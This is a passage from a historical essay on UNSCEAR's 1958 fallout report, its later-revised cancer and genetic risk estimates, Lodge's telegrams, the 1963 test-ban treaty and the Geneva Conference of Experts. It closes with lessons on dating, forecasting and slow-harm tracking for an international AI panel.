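| Leukaemia risk from a slow dose | About 0.23% per sievert | About 0.5% per sievert | Understated the harm |
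| Risk of fatal cancer of any kind | No estimate | About 5% per sievert | Greatly understated the harm |
| Dose that doubles the natural mutation rate | 0.1 to 1 sievert | About 1 sievert | Mostly overstated the harm |

The experts assumed that a tenth of the strontium in the stratosphere came down each year, so a fifth of it would decay before it landed. According to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an annex to UNSCEAR's 2000 report, only 2 or 3 percent decayed before landing, which implies that it stayed up for about a year on average.

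This mattered because the experts used the fallout that stations were measuring to estimate how much debris was still in the air. The more slowly debris comes down, the more of it must be overhead to produce a given rate of fallout. By their equations, even if all tests had stopped at the end of 1958, the average strontium-90 on the ground where people lived would have risen from 370 to about 850 becquerels per square metre by the early 1970s. If debris stayed up for an average of one year, the same starting values give a rise to only about 440, within three years.

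The experts also wrongly assumed that the strontium in food depended on the total in the soil, which declines slowly. Much of it came from fresh fallout on leaves. UNSCEAR's later models separately count the current year's fallout, stored food from the previous year and uptake through roots. American forecasts made in 1959 with the same soil assumption gave lifetime doses about twice as high as they should have been.

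UNSCEAR's dose estimates changed little after the large tests ended. In 1982 it estimated that the worldwide average dose from fallout had peaked at 0.14 mSv in 1963. In 2000 it revised that 1963 peak to 0.11 mSv.

The largest error made radiation look safer than it is. The experts expected a year of natural radiation, about 1 mSv to the marrow, to cause 6,800 leukaemias among 3 billion people. For the same dose to the whole body, the later risk estimate gives 150,000 fatal cancers of all kinds, about 22 times as many.

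The limited knowledge of the time is enough to explain the lower figure, though governments that tested bombs had reason to like it. Leukaemia appeared among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki within a few years, but radiation takes ten years to several decades to cause most cancers of the lung, breast, stomach and other organs, so few of these had appeared by 1958. The alarming Soviet estimate that December covered only leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage, so even a government that wanted high numbers had missed the same cancers.

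For inherited effects, the experts estimated that a year of natural radiation would cause anywhere from 21,500 to 860,000 serious genetic effects in a world of 5 billion people. Four years later, UNSCEAR thought the doubling dose for slow exposure was probably 1 sievert or more, which implied a number near the low end of that range. Studies of the survivors' children have found no clear increase in inherited disease.

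Political interest could best explain why the experts left carbon-14 out of their genetic totals. The United States was promoting "clean" bombs, powered mainly by fusion, which produce less strontium but plenty of carbon-14. The experts stated the omission openly and explained that carbon-14 delivers its dose over a much longer time. The omission turned out to matter a great deal. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, cites UNSCEAR's 1993 estimate of 30 million person-sieverts from all atmospheric tests, most of it from carbon-14 over thousands of years.

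At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, that dose implies 1.5 million deaths, or about 3,400 for each of the 440 megatons exploded. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of Soviet bombs, estimated about 10,000 victims per megaton, counting carbon-14. His article suited Soviet policy that year, but his estimate was within a factor of three of the later figure.

Even an accurate world total would not have shown the harm to the people fallout hurt most. The Bravo test gave 67 people on Rongelap an average external dose of 1.9 sieverts. Together with the islanders on Ailinginae and Utirik, they received about 160 person-sieverts before they were evacuated, far too little to noticeably change a world total of 30 million person-sieverts.

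On the whole, ignorance explains the early errors better than politics does. The committee admitted in 1958 that it might be underestimating or exaggerating the hazard, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*.

### Lodge's telegrams

Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, had announced the American plan for a UN study in 1955. On 2 May 1958, as the committee was finishing its report, he sent Washington a confidential telegram asking for a basic change in what the government told the public about fallout. He wrote that by "always belittling" the hazard, the government had let the Soviets present the United States as "the apologist for fallout".

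Lodge wanted officials to explain the genetic and other effects in plain language, deplore any damage, and publish worldwide fallout data promptly and regularly. He also wanted them to back the committee's scientific conclusions fully. His reasons were partly tactical. He thought the Soviet Union might not have stopped testing, and that the United States might one day want to oppose tests while the Soviets continued them.

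His second telegram from USUN, on 14 May, was secret and more worried. He expected the report to increase the pressure to stop testing, even though it showed that tests caused only a fraction of the harm from medical and natural radiation. He listed passages that newspapers and other governments might use, such as the statement that rice eaters could get five times the marrow dose of milk drinkers. On the worst assumptions in the draft, continued testing could cause 30,000 leukaemias, 170,000 bone tumours and 120,000 major genetic defects a year. (The bone tumours were largely a false alarm. Later estimates put the risk of fatal bone cancer at about a tenth of the risk of leukaemia for the same dose.)

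Lodge admitted that few of these facts were new and that many came from a report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but he worried that the UN's name would bring them worldwide attention and authority. His worry is good evidence of how the committee could have influence without discovering anything. A government in Asia might dismiss an American academy's report as American, but it could hardly say the same of a text that Indian, Japanese and Soviet scientists had worked on.

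A Belgian draft of the conclusion stated that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health. Lodge predicted that people would read this as a call to suspend tests, but the State Department considered it the best wording it could get. A month later, the American delegate accepted nearly the same sentence. The United States therefore signed reluctantly, as the earlier argument about signatures requires, although it also preferred this wording to the Soviet alternative, which called for an outright end to testing.

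Lodge advised that if the government was moving towards a suspension, it had to announce the new policy before the report came out. The committee sent its report to the Secretary-General on 13 June, and he distributed it on 10 August, according to the United Nations. On 22 August, twelve days after the report came out, President Eisenhower announced his offer to suspend tests.

The American government did become somewhat more candid. In June 1958 its delegate voted for an Indian sentence that named nuclear tests as the main current source of rising contamination worldwide. The sentence failed, with five members in favor, five against, and five abstaining, including the Soviet Union. The following May, Charles Dunham, who headed biology and medicine at the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that past tests might cause 500 "greater or lesser tragedies" a year in the United States for thirty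 years, according to the newspaper report *Effect of Fallout*. Four years earlier, the Commission's Willard Libby had seen no real hazard to immediate health. UNSCEAR doesn't deserve all the credit for this change, since the US National Academy of Sciences had also reported on radiation in the meantime. Neither the vote nor the testimony proves that anyone followed Lodge's advice.

### From the reports to the 1963 treaty

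The IAEA credits the 1958 and 1962 reports together with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty, while UNEP credits the 1958 report alone. Neither explains how the reports influenced the treaty. For either claim to be true, UNSCEAR's reporting must have helped to persuade people that fallout was harmful, this belief must have made testing politically damaging, and that damage must have pushed three governments towards a treaty.

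UNSCEAR's reports probably helped to persuade people, but protesters, journalists and other scientists had already made testing politically difficult before the first one appeared. Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a talk he had, as secretary of state, with Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss handed him a report of 7 May 1958 in which the Commission's advisers warned that widespread unease about fallout was leading to a crisis over testing. They thought much of the unease rested on exaggerated arguments, but they still recommended that the president offer to reduce fallout sharply.

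The weakest link is between UNSCEAR's reports and what states did. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. 1962 and 1961 were the two biggest years of atmospheric testing by explosive force. *The Effects of Ionising Radiations on Human Populations* dates UNSCEAR's second report to September 1962, which was in the middle of this peak.

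France is an even better test of the claim. It was a founding member of UNSCEAR and voted with the majority against the Soviet proposal in 1958, so it accepted the milder conclusion that ending fallout would benefit health. But its government wanted a bomb, and it exploded its first in 1960, refused to sign the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

Several other causes could explain the treaty, but each leaves something out:

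| Possible cause | What it helps to explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings on fallout | Why the treaty bans tests in the air but allows them underground | Why the biggest tests followed the first report |
| Public protest | Why leaders wanted to be seen to act | Why they took until 1963 |
| The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 | Why agreement came within a year of it | Why the agreement was about tests |
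| Better detection | Why the ban covers tests that rivals could detect from outside | Why anyone wanted a ban |
| Fear that more states would get the bomb | Why the treaty was open to all states | Why they could still test underground |

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the test-ban negotiations based partly on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists who took part, describes two powers with large nuclear arsenals as frightening and the spread of such arsenals to other states as "even more horrendous". By contrast, *Health Effects* (Burkart, Kellerer and colleagues) attributes the treaty to public concern about fallout and reduced international rivalry. It cites UNSCEAR's 1993 report, so the committee may have been more modest about its own role than its admirers are. In 1957, a committee of the Federation of American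 Scientists concluded that fallout deserved "moderate weight" in decisions about testing, which should rest mainly on other grounds.

The treaty's text shows a concern with fallout. Its preamble mentions ending the radioactive contamination of the environment, much as the committee had in 1958, and the treaty bans even underground tests if their debris crosses a border. But negotiators could have taken these ideas from many sources. American officials also had their own government's assessment, the Federal Radiation Council's *Health Implications of Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Testing Through 1961* (1962).

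The official claim is therefore too strong. UNSCEAR made it harder for any government to deny that fallout was harmful. This probably had more effect on which tests the treaty banned than on when the three powers signed it.

### A committee that served delay

The historian Soraya Boudia, however, argues that political leaders used international expertise on radiation to restore public trust, and that UNSCEAR helped them put off a test ban, the more radical solution that activists wanted. Nestor Herran likewise finds that an interest in playing down fallout shaped the committee.

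Much of the record supports the claim that the nuclear powers used UNSCEAR to put off a test ban. In 1955 Lodge hoped that data would calm unjustified fears, and in 1957 the United States pointed out that UNSCEAR was already at work. The committee's first full report came two years and eight months after the resolution that created it, and the tests continued in the meantime. But nobody can show that the nuclear powers would have agreed on a ban in those years if the committee had not existed.

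UNSCEAR could still have had real influence under this reading, because a government can't be sure what a committee will do once it exists. In 1955 Lodge expected UNSCEAR to reassure people, but by May 1958 he feared its report. The resolution also set a deadline of July 1958, so any government that used the study as an excuse for waiting would lose that excuse then.

Reassuring the public also did not always require hiding the hazard. In his first telegram, Lodge argued that regular publication of fallout data would "dispel honest fear and defeat alarmists". Boudia could fairly count this proposal as an attempt to restore trust, but publishing the data would also have given the public better information.

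### The Conference of Experts

Another group of scientists had a much faster effect that summer. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to decide whether a control system could detect secret nuclear tests. Four Western and four Eastern countries took part, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The governments chose the experts with the negotiations in mind. Dulles records that Strauss suggested the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department, the CIA and the president's science adviser agree on the American team.

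The experts concluded that about 170 land posts, with some ships and aircraft, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons if inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The next day, Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a permanent ban and a one-year suspension of American tests. Talks began on 31 October.

The conference had an advantage over UNSCEAR because it had one technical question to answer, and governments needed the answer before they could negotiate. UNSCEAR's report covered everything from X-rays to heredity and left each government to decide what to do in response. But the two bodies may have needed each other. Public alarm about fallout gave Washington more reason to hold the conference, but Washington would still have had good reason to refuse a ban if there had been no plausible way to detect cheating.

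New data soon cast doubt on the experts' answer. In October 1958 American underground tests produced seismic signals that were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had expected. By early 1959 American scientists thought the proposed network would perform about as well on 20-kiloton explosions as the experts had promised for five-kiloton ones. Soviet negotiators were reluctant to reopen an agreed report on the basis of one side's new data. Jacobson and Stein describe the search for a new technical agreement, in which one working group agreed on how to detect explosions at high altitude but a second, on underground tests, deadlocked. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests.

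### Findings that expire

So part of the Geneva report was out of date within about five months, and seismology moves slowly compared with AI. At the doubling rate the AI Panel cites, a figure for the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete could be accurate when the panel publishes it in July and too low by a factor of three to six when governments discuss it the following May.

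UNSCEAR had much more time to correct itself than an AI panel would. A sievert did the same harm in 2000 as in 1958, so regulators could still use the old estimates as later scientists improved them. We therefore can't tell from UNSCEAR's record whether an annual report is fast enough for AI. The record does suggest that the panel should put an expiry date on findings about what current systems can do. So should experts answering any narrow question that Washington and Beijing might put to them in their new dialogue, such as whether either could detect the secret training of a very large model. The Geneva experts had no agreed procedure for revising their answer, and the negotiators suffered for it.

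One advantage of a fast-moving subject is that people can check forecasts quickly. UNSCEAR needed decades to learn how many kinds of cancer it had missed. The AI Panel could publish a few dated forecasts each year and score them in its next report. For example, it could forecast the length of software tasks that leading systems will complete in half of their attempts by the following May. After three reports, readers would know whether the panel tended to expect too much or too little.

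But good forecasts of what AI can do would reveal little about harms that take years to appear, such as the effects of growing up with AI tutors and companions. UNSCEAR made its biggest error on slow harms like these. Its members counted the leukaemias that had already appeared among the survivors but had no figure for cancers that take longer to develop. The AI Panel could reduce the risk of a similar error by listing the harms that nobody could have detected yet and the earliest year a study might find each one.
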